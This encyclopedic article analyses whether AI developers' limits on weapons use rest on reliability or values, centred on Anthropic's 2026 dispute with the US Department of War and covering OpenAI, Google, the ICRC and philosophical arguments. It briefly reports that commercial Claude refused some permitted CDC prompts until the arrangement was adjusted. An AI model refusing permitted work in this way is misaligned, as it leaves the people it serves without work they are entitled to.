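# Reliability-based and values-based restrictions on AI in weapons

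## Autonomous weapons, general-purpose AI and the 2026 dispute

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have had such weapons since the early 1980s, many of them defensive systems that follow fixed rules and shoot at other machines. More recently, they have begun to buy general-purpose AI models, which can read, plan, write software and operate other programs. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. One developer, the San Francisco company Anthropic, refuses to let its model, Claude, choose and attack targets by itself. In 2026 that refusal led to an open break with the US Department of Defense, which has used the secondary title Department of War since September 2025.

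A refusal like this may be reliability-based or values-based. It is reliability-based if the developer thinks the model would make too many errors or unpredictable ones, a reason that better engineering could in principle remove. It is values-based if the developer thinks the task is wrong for a machine however well the machine does it, and no test result would change that view. Both kinds of restriction can appear in a contract as the same wording, so a customer who wants to know whether the refusal will ever end has to find out which kind it is.

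### Weapons and advisory tools

The Department's Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning an operator watches and can halt an attack.

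The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, is an autonomous weapon already in use. When more missiles are approaching a ship than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the gun's algorithm, which then targets and fires at the missiles by itself. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described it to the podcast host Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. By his count, about 40 militaries have fielded some kind of autonomous weapon. The software in these weapons is mostly old and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

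A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Horowitz's example is a missile that homes in on enemy radar. A pilot judges that a certain radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile in flight, and it will hit the radar even if the radar is on the roof of a school. So a weapon can be beyond human control for its whole flight and still be semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target before launch.

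With newer munitions, this difference is rather small. Horowitz describes a loitering munition, which waits over an area before striking, with an image classifier trained on pictures of Russian tanks. A soldier launches the munition towards an area, where it checks images until the classifier reports a tank, and the munition then attacks it. No person chose that tank, so the weapon is autonomous, although its task is hardly broader than the missile's. Some Ukrainian attack drones are harder to categorise. A pilot steers the drone by data link, and if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, onboard software steers it to the target, perhaps using a library of permitted targets. The drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot had already chosen the target, but autonomous for that last kilometre if the software chooses one after the link drops.

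Decision-support tools gather and interpret information and may recommend an action, but they are not weapons, and a person decides what to do. The best known is the Maven Smart System, a dashboard for commanders at the top US military headquarters. It combines public and classified information about enemy forces and can recommend fairly specific next steps. Horowitz worries more about tools like this than about drones because of automation bias, the habit of trusting an algorithm more than its reliability warrants. The training and procedures that guard against this bias in the field do not necessarily reach senior leaders.

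Autonomous targeting means that a machine selects and engages the target, rather than advising a person who does so. Public argument often blurs this distinction. Horowitz did not dispute the substance of Anthropic's position but objected to its phrase "fully autonomous weapons", saying that nobody knows what it means.

### How a general-purpose model could enter a weapon

The algorithm in a Phalanx does one thing, whereas Claude and its competitors are large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and then produce text, code or instructions for other software on request. A model that only writes answers has no effect until somebody reads them. With access to tools, the same model can retrieve files, run programs and carry out a long series of steps without further direction. Any system that takes commands from software, including a weapon, could in principle be one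 of those tools.

The model's least controversial role is as an analyst, summarizing reports or intercepted messages for an officer. Anthropic has listed intelligence analysis among Claude's uses in the Department, along with simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Department has not published a full list. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that Claude played some part in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

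A model used as a planner also proposes what to do, which can include what to strike and in what order. An officer still approves the plan, so on paper a person has selected every target. That is clearly true if the officer checks each target against the evidence, but an officer who approves a long list in a few minutes has left most of the choice to the model. The weapon's official category is the same in both cases.

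Anthropic refuses to let its model fill the third role, selecting targets and firing on them. Drawing on the evidence in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges described this role as Claude identifying an object, classifying it as a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Department had put any frontier model in that role. A month earlier, Horowitz had said that as far as he knew the Pentagon had not been asking for this use, and that Anthropic was worried about a possible future request.

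There is also an engineering obstacle. Customers mostly reach frontier models through the cloud, over a network from a data centre. An autonomous weapon has to keep working when the link fails, so its software has to run on the weapon itself, or "at the edge". Horowitz concludes that a model available only through the cloud almost by definition cannot power an autonomous weapon. This seems right for a munition flying into heavy jamming, but less convincing for a weapon under continuous supervision, which needs a working link anyway (Horowitz allows for this exception). The obstacle also doesn't limit the planner, because planning happens at headquarters, where a network connection is available.

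### Where a developer can put a restriction

A developer can rule out a use in three places, and Anthropic has used all three in its commercial product. The differences between them matter because Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Department used, had working restrictions in only some of them.

The simplest place to put a restriction is the contract. A usage policy lists what the customer agrees not to do with the model. The Department's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Such a promise restrains the customer only to the extent that someone can detect a breach. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions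 for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy on the Department's systems and could not directly see how the Department was using the model.

Training is the second place where a developer can set restrictions. Anthropic trains its models to decline certain requests, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, and more broadly to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Trained refusals work without any contract term and whether or not anyone is monitoring use. They are also less precise than a contract, since the model may decline requests that the developer would allow. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. Claude Gov has different guardrails, partly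 so that it will handle classified material that the commercial model might refuse.

Once a Claude model is delivered, its trained refusals are fixed. To change them, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. The Department and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operational use, so they may discover refusals beforehand, though no test covers every prompt.

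A developer can also run separate software that monitors use. On the commercial Claude, this software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything or change what the model does.

The limits that counted for the Department were therefore the contract and whatever refusals training had left in the model. The two sides negotiated over the contract, but much of the Department's later case concerned fears that the model might not perform in the middle of an operation, or that Anthropic might tamper with it.

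### The dispute from July 2025 to November 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. Both prohibitions were in Anthropic's usage policy at the time, as they had been when the Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

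The dispute began over GenAI.mil, a Department platform on which the two sides meant to deploy Claude. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the appeals court, the Department told the company in September 2025 to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". This standard, also worded as "any lawful use", lets the customer use the model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

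Some accounts put the demand later. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, describes it as a reaction to Anthropic's inquiries about how the military had used Claude, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* dates it to January 2026. The California court's undisputed facts, which are better evidence, place it in the fall of 2025. The January date may reflect a memorandum of 9 January, in which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

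From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language by email. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei in Washington and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not accept the standard by then, the Department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei wrote that military decisions belonged to the Department and not to private companies, but that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

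On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others that depended on them. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic received formal notices, dated 3 March, on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

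The case has run through two courts because the notices relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies only to the Department and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from its national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March.

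In California, Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April decision undid the California injunction. That appears to be a mistake, since Lin's later order describes the injunction as having been in force for more than five months.

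On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The ruling struck down the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and barred agencies from carrying out the President's ban. It left the Department free to choose another supplier, and on 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department was already fast-tracking its migration to other models.

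On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one, accepting that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Neither ruling cancels the other, so the Department may exclude Claude from its own contracts and from subcontracts for its work, but under the August ruling it may not forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

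On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials filed a brief in support and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

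The government argues that the military must be free to use any model in its systems for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses would hold a veto over operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that authority over those operations belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company".

Anthropic holds that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets by themselves, and that mass surveillance of Americans with AI would violate fundamental rights in ways existing law does not anticipate. It accepts that the Department makes the military decisions and may buy from another supplier, but it will not supply Claude without limits on both uses.

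## How to tell a reliability restriction from a values restriction

### Definitions

A reliability-based restriction, which rests on a system's errors or unpredictability, is complete only if it specifies the system, the task, the conditions in which the system would operate and how much failure is too much. For example, if a developer writes that its model may not choose targets in cities until it mistakes civilians for soldiers less often than trained troops do, the customer knows exactly what would end the restriction. Most real restrictions leave out the conditions or the limit on failure, and some leave out both.

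A values-based restriction does not depend on how reliable the system is. The task may be wrong whoever performs it, or wrong only when a machine performs it. Arguments about weapons are nearly always of the second kind, because the law of war already lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers.

A developer with a reliability-based restriction refuses a use when the system's error rate at the task, in the given conditions, is higher than the developer will tolerate, or when nobody knows the rate well enough to say. A developer with a values-based restriction refuses the use at any error rate, including zero. Choosing the highest tolerable rate is partly a moral decision, so both restrictions involve values, but a developer who has chosen one accepts that some machine could meet it.

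Strictly, the definitions classify the reasons for a restriction, and one restriction can have several. A developer may think both that its model makes too many errors to choose targets and that no machine should choose them. Better test results would then remove the first reason, but the developer would still refuse. A customer who has heard only about the errors could spend years on engineering that doesn't get the restriction lifted.

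### Four tests

Two clear cases show how the tests work. The maker of an automatic landing system imposes a reliability restriction when it forbids airlines to use the system in fog because nobody has tested it in fog. An engineer who refuses to build a machine that tortures prisoners is applying a values restriction, even if the machine would inflict exactly the pain its operator specified and never kill by accident or take the wrong prisoner.

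The zero-error test is to ask whether the restriction would lapse if the system made no errors and its maker had good evidence of that. The evidence condition is needed because an untested system might already be flawless without its maker knowing. The restriction on the landing system would lapse. In the torture machine case, the engineer still refuses even though the case already assumes no errors. The test follows directly from the definitions, and a frank answer to it would make the other tests unnecessary, but company texts seldom contain one.

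The substitution test is to ask whether the restriction would also apply to a person, or another tool, doing the same task. A reliability restriction might bar one automatic landing system from landing in fog, but it would allow a trained pilot or a rival system that has passed its fog trials. A values restriction, such as a ban on torture, covers a human interrogator and every machine. With weapons, only the answer about other tools separates the two kinds, because both may allow a person to do the task. Someone who thinks killing is wrong for machines in particular will forbid every machine, while someone who merely distrusts one model will allow a better one.

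The evidence test is to ask what would change the developer's mind. The landing system's maker could say in advance that it wants several hundred approaches in fog, some of them with a failed sensor, and could name the result it needs. No trial of the torture machine could change the engineer's mind, though a moral argument conceivably might. A developer that asks for "better reliability" without giving a figure passes this test only in part. A developer that rejects each good result and asks for a better one is behaving as if its restriction were based on values, even if it has written that the ground is reliability.

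The waiver test is whether the customer can set the restriction aside by accepting the risk. A test pilot flying alone can accept the danger of an untried landing system, and the maker will probably agree because the system has to be tested, but an airline cannot accept that danger on behalf of its passengers. A customer who wants to torture a prisoner cannot waive the restriction at all, because the wrong is done to the prisoner, and the UN Convention against Torture allows no exception even in war.

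This is the weakest of the four tests. A "yes" is good evidence of a reliability ground, because few people believe that a customer's consent can make a moral wrong acceptable. A "no" proves little, because the risk of a bad autonomous weapon falls largely on civilians and on soldiers who have no say, and a developer worried only about errors might still refuse the waiver. Armed forces have officials whose job is to accept such risks on other people's behalf, and the Department's complaint is partly that a supplier should defer to them.

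### Anthropic's two limits

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gives different reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance. A day later, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gave reliability as the reason for the weapons limit and fundamental rights as the reason for the surveillance limit.

Surveillance is the easier of the two to classify. Amodei calls it "incompatible with democratic values". His example is data that the government can already buy without a warrant, such as records of people's movements, web browsing and associations. Each record means little alone, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of each person's life, for the whole population. A model with fewer errors would make this worse, so the restriction is values-based under the zero-error test.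 It would also apply to a rival's model. It is less clear whether it would apply to people, because the objection is partly to the scale, which no human staff could match.

The limit on mass surveillance also applies only domestically. Anthropic supports foreign intelligence work, and Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues note in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that the limit presumably allows mass surveillance of other countries' citizens. A worry about errors would hardly depend on nationality, but a view about what a democratic government owes its own citizens could.

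This restriction also rests, to a lesser extent, on reliability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also warned the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Better engineering could remove that worry without affecting the main objection.

Amodei comes close to answering the zero-error test directly. He calls partially autonomous weapons vital and writes that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He would be unlikely to call fully autonomous weapons potentially critical if he thought the task wrong for any machine. The substitution test also suggests a reliability restriction, because he objects to frontier AI systems and not to purpose-built software with a long record.

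Anthropic has only partly answered the evidence test. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department did not accept. The offer makes sense only if more reliability would matter. But he gives no error rate or conditions, and he does not say who would judge the results. A full reliability-based restriction names four things, and Anthropic has supplied two of them, the system and the task.

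Anthropic also has not measured the failures. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, it has never tested Claude for either use. This seems to conflict with Amodei's emails to the Department, which, by the court's account, based the safety concern on Claude's training and testing. The two are consistent if he meant general testing, which reveals how Claude goes wrong in ordinary work, and the complaint refers to trials of targeting in particular. In that case, "not reliable enough" is an inference from failures elsewhere. That inference is reasonable, and the maker of the landing system reasons similarly about fog, but it is weaker than a measured result.

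In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, the complaint bases both limits on Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "risks and limitations". Its two examples are Claude's capacity to make mistakes and its unprecedented ability to analyse massive amounts of data. The second is a strength rather than a limitation, and Anthropic objects to that use because Claude would do it well. The complaint therefore puts a reliability ground and a values ground under one technical-sounding heading, perhaps because a court will more readily give weight to a manufacturer's knowledge of its product than to its morals.

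By demanding "any lawful use", the Department was in effect offering to take responsibility itself, and Anthropic refused. As explained above, that refusal does not make the weapons limit values-based. Amodei's stated concern is for American troops and civilians, who would bear the consequences of a mistake but would not sign the contract.

There is also some evidence that at least one of the limits was not absolute. In a court declaration, Emil Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The account is one-sided, and the court's order does not record which limit was at issue. If it is accurate, Anthropic was willing to lift a limit case by case, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the use is always wrong. But Anthropic would still have made the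 decision, and Michael understandably took this as a demand for an approval role in operations.

### The judgment of trained troops

One sentence about weapons is harder to classify as reliability-based or values-based. Amodei writes that without proper oversight, such weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" that trained troops show every day, and that they need guardrails that do not exist today.

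Judgment could mean a skill, such as noticing that the man with the rifle is a farmer or that an enemy is trying to surrender, which a machine may miss. The restriction would then be based on reliability, and a machine that judged as well as troops do would satisfy it. Judgment could also mean something that only a person can bring to a decision to kill, because only a person can feel how serious it is or be held responsible for it. In that case the restriction would be values-based, since no level of machine performance would be good enough, and its rationale would be close to the arguments from dignity and responsibility that critics make against all machine targeting.

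The wording favours reading "judgment" as a skill rather than a moral capacity. People speak of relying on something when they mean its performance. Amodei also objects to weapons without proper oversight and says that the guardrails are missing today, which fits a lack of skill better than a lack of moral judgment, because no guardrail could supply moral judgment to a machine.

Even so, the sentence adds to the point about error rates, since he begins it with "in addition". It concerns the weapon together with the arrangements around it, such as limits on where it may operate and some means of stopping it, which even a model with excellent scores would need. This reason for restriction is probably best classed as reliability-based, but it applies to the whole system and not just the model. The moral reading remains possible, and if he objects to machine killing on ethical grounds anywhere,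 he does so in this sentence.

### Wrong, or too early

Several commentators took both limits to be moral. Beck (2026), in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, calls them "ethical red lines", and so does Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But Human Rights Watch's objections to autonomous weapons are mostly about performance. It argues that they would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, would miss subtle clues to people's intentions, and could disproportionately harm some groups because of biased software. It also argues that opaque systems make it difficult to hold anyone accountable, an objection that could apply to an accurate weapon too.

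A company can have a moral motive for keeping a restriction that is based on reliability. An engineer who refuses on grounds of conscience to approve an unsafe bridge will approve it once it is safe. Anthropic told the California court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei refused the Department's terms as a matter of conscience. Words like "ethical" and "values" are therefore weak evidence of which kind of restriction a company has, and the zero-error test is a better guide.

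Dorsey and colleagues, five academics who advise on legal reviews of military technology, interpret Anthropic's stance in three ways in a single article. They first describe it as based more on ethical and legal principle than on technical performance. They then argue that its limits are mainly about managing legal risk. Later they suggest that Anthropic may be issuing a product warning, since language models make errors and may not be ready for anything as volatile as war. This last reading, which treats autonomous targeting by Claude as premature but not necessarily wrong, seems closest to what Anthropic wrote.

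In a letter to the court supporting Anthropic, dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google made the same distinction between what AI cannot do reliably and what it should not be used for. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* quotes them as saying that existing AI cannot "safely or reliably" handle fully autonomous lethal targeting, and that it "should not be available" for mass surveillance of Americans.

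Secretary Hegseth treated the limits as ideology. In a post on 27 February he denounced the "ideological whims of Big Tech", although three days earlier, in the meeting with Amodei, he had called the company's concerns "understandable". The Department can fairly reply that the reason for a restriction makes no difference in the middle of an operation, because a commander who cannot use a tool is equally stuck whether its maker has engineering doubts or moral ones.

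The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view of the statute it was applying. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt that the company's intentions were noble. The reason for a restriction still matters for planning, because the Department can use it to decide whether to wait for a better model or find another supplier.

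People can easily fail to record whether a concern they heard was about reliability or values. As part of his case against the company, Michael complained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The California court found nothing in the record showing whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or had a moral or legal worry. Most customers would want a supplier to raise doubts about ability, but the Department feared moral questions of this sort. Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

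### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, recommended that states adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. It separated the two kinds of restriction more clearly than any of the companies has.

It proposed one ban on unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is a reliability-based restriction, and it shows why the definition has to cover unpredictability as well as frequent failure. A weapon could pass every trial without an error and still be banned if nobody could explain when it would go wrong. The ban would no longer apply once the weapon's designers could explain that.

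The ICRC proposed a separate ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". The ban would apply however accurate the weapon is and whoever built it, even when a human soldier would be allowed to shoot the same person. A Phalanx firing at missiles would not be covered, because its targets are objects.

The ICRC gives two reasons for the ban on targeting people, and only the ethical one, "to safeguard humanity", is purely about values. The legal reason is to uphold the rules that protect civilians and combatants *hors de combat*, meaning soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded, captured or have surrendered. A machine might in principle learn to recognise a surrender every time. That would weaken the legal reason but not the ethical one, so the ban would still pass the zero-error test.

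The ICRC proposed limits on all other autonomous weapons. States could confine them to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and could restrict how long and how widely they operate. The ICRC also proposed that a human supervisor be able to intervene in time. Most of these limits work like reliability restrictions, because narrowing the conditions can reduce errors without improving the machine.

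In March 2026, the ICRC (2026) repeated both bans and cited two precedents in which states acted before a weapon had caused widespread suffering: the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later protocol against blinding lasers. The laser protocol is about as pure a values-based restriction as weapons law contains, because a laser that blinds every soldier it hits is working as designed.

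The ICRC's ethical ban depends on whether the target is a person. Amodei defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without humans, and makes no exception for one that shoots only at drones. (The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" in Anthropic's contract terms may be narrower.) Anthropic's main objection is therefore probably not to machines killing people, since it would then have limited its restriction to weapons that target people.

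### Deference to existing law

Some restrictions fit neither definition. A developer may forbid only what the law forbids and leave the rest to the customer. OpenAI's contract with the Department comes close to this on weapons, although the company describes its position in stronger terms.

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause is narrower. It bars the Department from using the model to direct such weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

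The waiver test gives an unusual result here, because the Department is the customer and also writes one of the three authorities. If it relaxes its own policy, the restriction relaxes too. Human Rights Watch reports that this may already have begun, because Hegseth's January memorandum on AI apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

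OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that this is probably wrong, based on the published language, Supreme Court precedent and the standard treatise on American contract law. The language does seem to support that conclusion, since only the sentence about testing cites a dated document, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The sentence about human control mentions law, regulation and policy without dating any of them.

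The sentence on testing is a reliability condition. It requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system to be rigorously verified and tested in realistic environments. But OpenAI takes this requirement from the Department's directive and sets no standard of its own.

OpenAI also relies on practical barriers. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them and keeps staff with security clearances involved. These barriers may protect more than the clause does, although supplying models only through the cloud would not fully prevent their use in a weapon that stays in contact with a supervisor. They don't show whether a restriction is based on reliability or values, because a developer would build the same barriers for either reason, and OpenAI gives no reason for its restriction on weapons. It does say that it stayed out of classified work until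 2026 because its safeguards and systems were not ready. It signed an agreement once it judged that they were, which is how a reliability-based restriction should end.

Those who favor deferring to the law argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. OpenAI makes a similar appeal to the democratic process. Amodei, writing about surveillance, objects that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Dorsey and colleagues add that "any lawful use" does not settle who interprets the law when a supplier and an army disagree.

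The law could also require more than either company does. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that Anthropic and the Department both overlook duties under the law of war that do not depend on how safe Claude is. One is the duty to review a strike's effect on civilians, and the critic accuses US forces in Iran of approving AI-generated targets in bulk without that review. A person approved those targets, so neither Anthropic's weapons limit nor OpenAI's clause would have applied.

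A developer may also restrict a use to protect itself. Dorsey and colleagues point out that if states adopt stricter rules, companies deeply involved in weapons could face legal and reputational damage. This reason is purely commercial, and a government promise to cover the losses might remove much of it.

### Fear of concentrated power

In January 2026, a month before the ultimatum, Amodei published an essay that discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons together. The California court's order quotes its call for a "hard line" against abuses of AI within democracies and for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

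The general argument about weapons is that rulers have always needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and an army of obedient machines would not refuse. This looks like a values ground on the zero-error test, since a more reliable weapon makes the danger greater, but the task is not wrong in itself. The same weapon might be acceptable under a government with strong courts and a legislature that controls its use, and a private army of human soldiers loyal to one man would raise much the same fear. The evidence that would change this restriction is therefore about institutions.

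If Anthropic holds this view of weapons, it would have a reason to keep its limit even if Claude were perfectly reliable. The February statement does not mention that reason in connection with weapons, unless the missing "guardrails" are meant to cover it. A Department official who had read only the statement would expect the limit to end as the models improved, but might not after also reading the essay.

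### "Not by us"

A company can also decline a kind of work without claiming that the work is wrong for others, as Google did in its 2018 weapons pledge. Google had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project that April, and dozens resigned the following month.

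In June Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. On its face the weapons restriction was values-based. It did not mention errors, and it covered weapons fired by a person as well as autonomous ones. It also had no exception for cases where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, unlike the item before it, on technologies likely to cause overall harm.

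On the substitution test, however, Google's pledge looks more like abstaining from weapons work than condemning it. Google wrote that this was how it was "choosing to approach AI" and that there was "room for many voices". It did not ask other companies to refuse such work, and it promised to keep helping the military with cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Anthropic's position is slightly similar. It told the court that dropping its limits would erode its founding purpose, and it repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

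Google removed the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. Google said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, a test that the 2018 weapons item had left out. It did not argue that AI weapons had become more accurate, or that it had been wrong about the ethics of making them.

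## Arguments that machine targeting is wrong even if it works perfectly

Google never explained what was wrong with building weapons, but philosophers, lawyers and theologians have argued that it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill. They intend at least four of their arguments to hold however well the machine performs, and anyone who accepts one of these has grounds for a values-based restriction. But some of these arguments depend more on the machine making mistakes than their proponents intended.

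"Perfect" can mean two things here. It can mean that the machine always correctly identifies who is an enemy soldier and who is a prisoner, though such a machine could still recognise a surrender and fire anyway. It can also mean that, in addition, the machine never kills anyone whom the law of war protects. An argument against machine targeting can hold under the first assumption and fail under the second, stronger one.

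### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no mistake. It knows that they want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps to save the cost of guarding them or to frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues that there is nobody:

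1. It is wrong to fight by a means that typically leaves no one whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible, because a machine that learns from experience makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible, because orders influence the machine's choice of targets but do not determine it.
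4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by arguing that the least we owe an enemy is to accept responsibility for killing him, and that otherwise we treat him "like vermin". He adds that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why he died. On premise 4, Sparrow allows that a future machine might be able to suffer, but says it would then be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier. He compares machines between ordinary weapons and moral persons to child soldiers, who make choices but cannot fully answer for them.

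His argument covers fewer weapons than Directive 3000.09 does. It applies to machines that form and revise something like beliefs and goals, and he thinks a weapon that merely steers itself to a target raises no new problem. The argument would therefore not apply to the Phalanx. A frontier model that plans over many steps, and sometimes does things its developer did not foresee, is closer to what he describes.

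The premise about the commander is the most disputed. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he is responsible for the killings the children carried out. It is also negligent to hand a learner the car keys and stay at home. On their view, anyone who gives a deadly task to something nearly competent to do it is responsible for the result.

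Sparrow anticipated part of this. He agrees that we could insist on blaming the commander, but says that we would then sometimes punish officers for things they could not control, so the injustice would fall on them instead of on the enemy. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that an officer could accept responsibility in advance in exchange for the prestige of the post. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, shares the responsibility across the military chain of command. Advance consent removes much of the unfairness to the officer. It does less for the relatives, who would learn who had agreed to take the blame but might still not learn why the machine killed their son.

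The responsibility gap argument is mainly about failure, though better target recognition would not close the gap. The machine in Sparrow's example knew exactly whom it was bombing, so a machine that never misidentified a target could still commit the same crime. The example could not arise if the machine also never killed unlawfully. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, find it "mysterious" why it should matter that nobody would answer for a mistake if the machine never makes one. Premise 1 also covers lawful deaths, but the commander seems a good enough candidate for responsibility there, since the machine did what the commander sent it to do.

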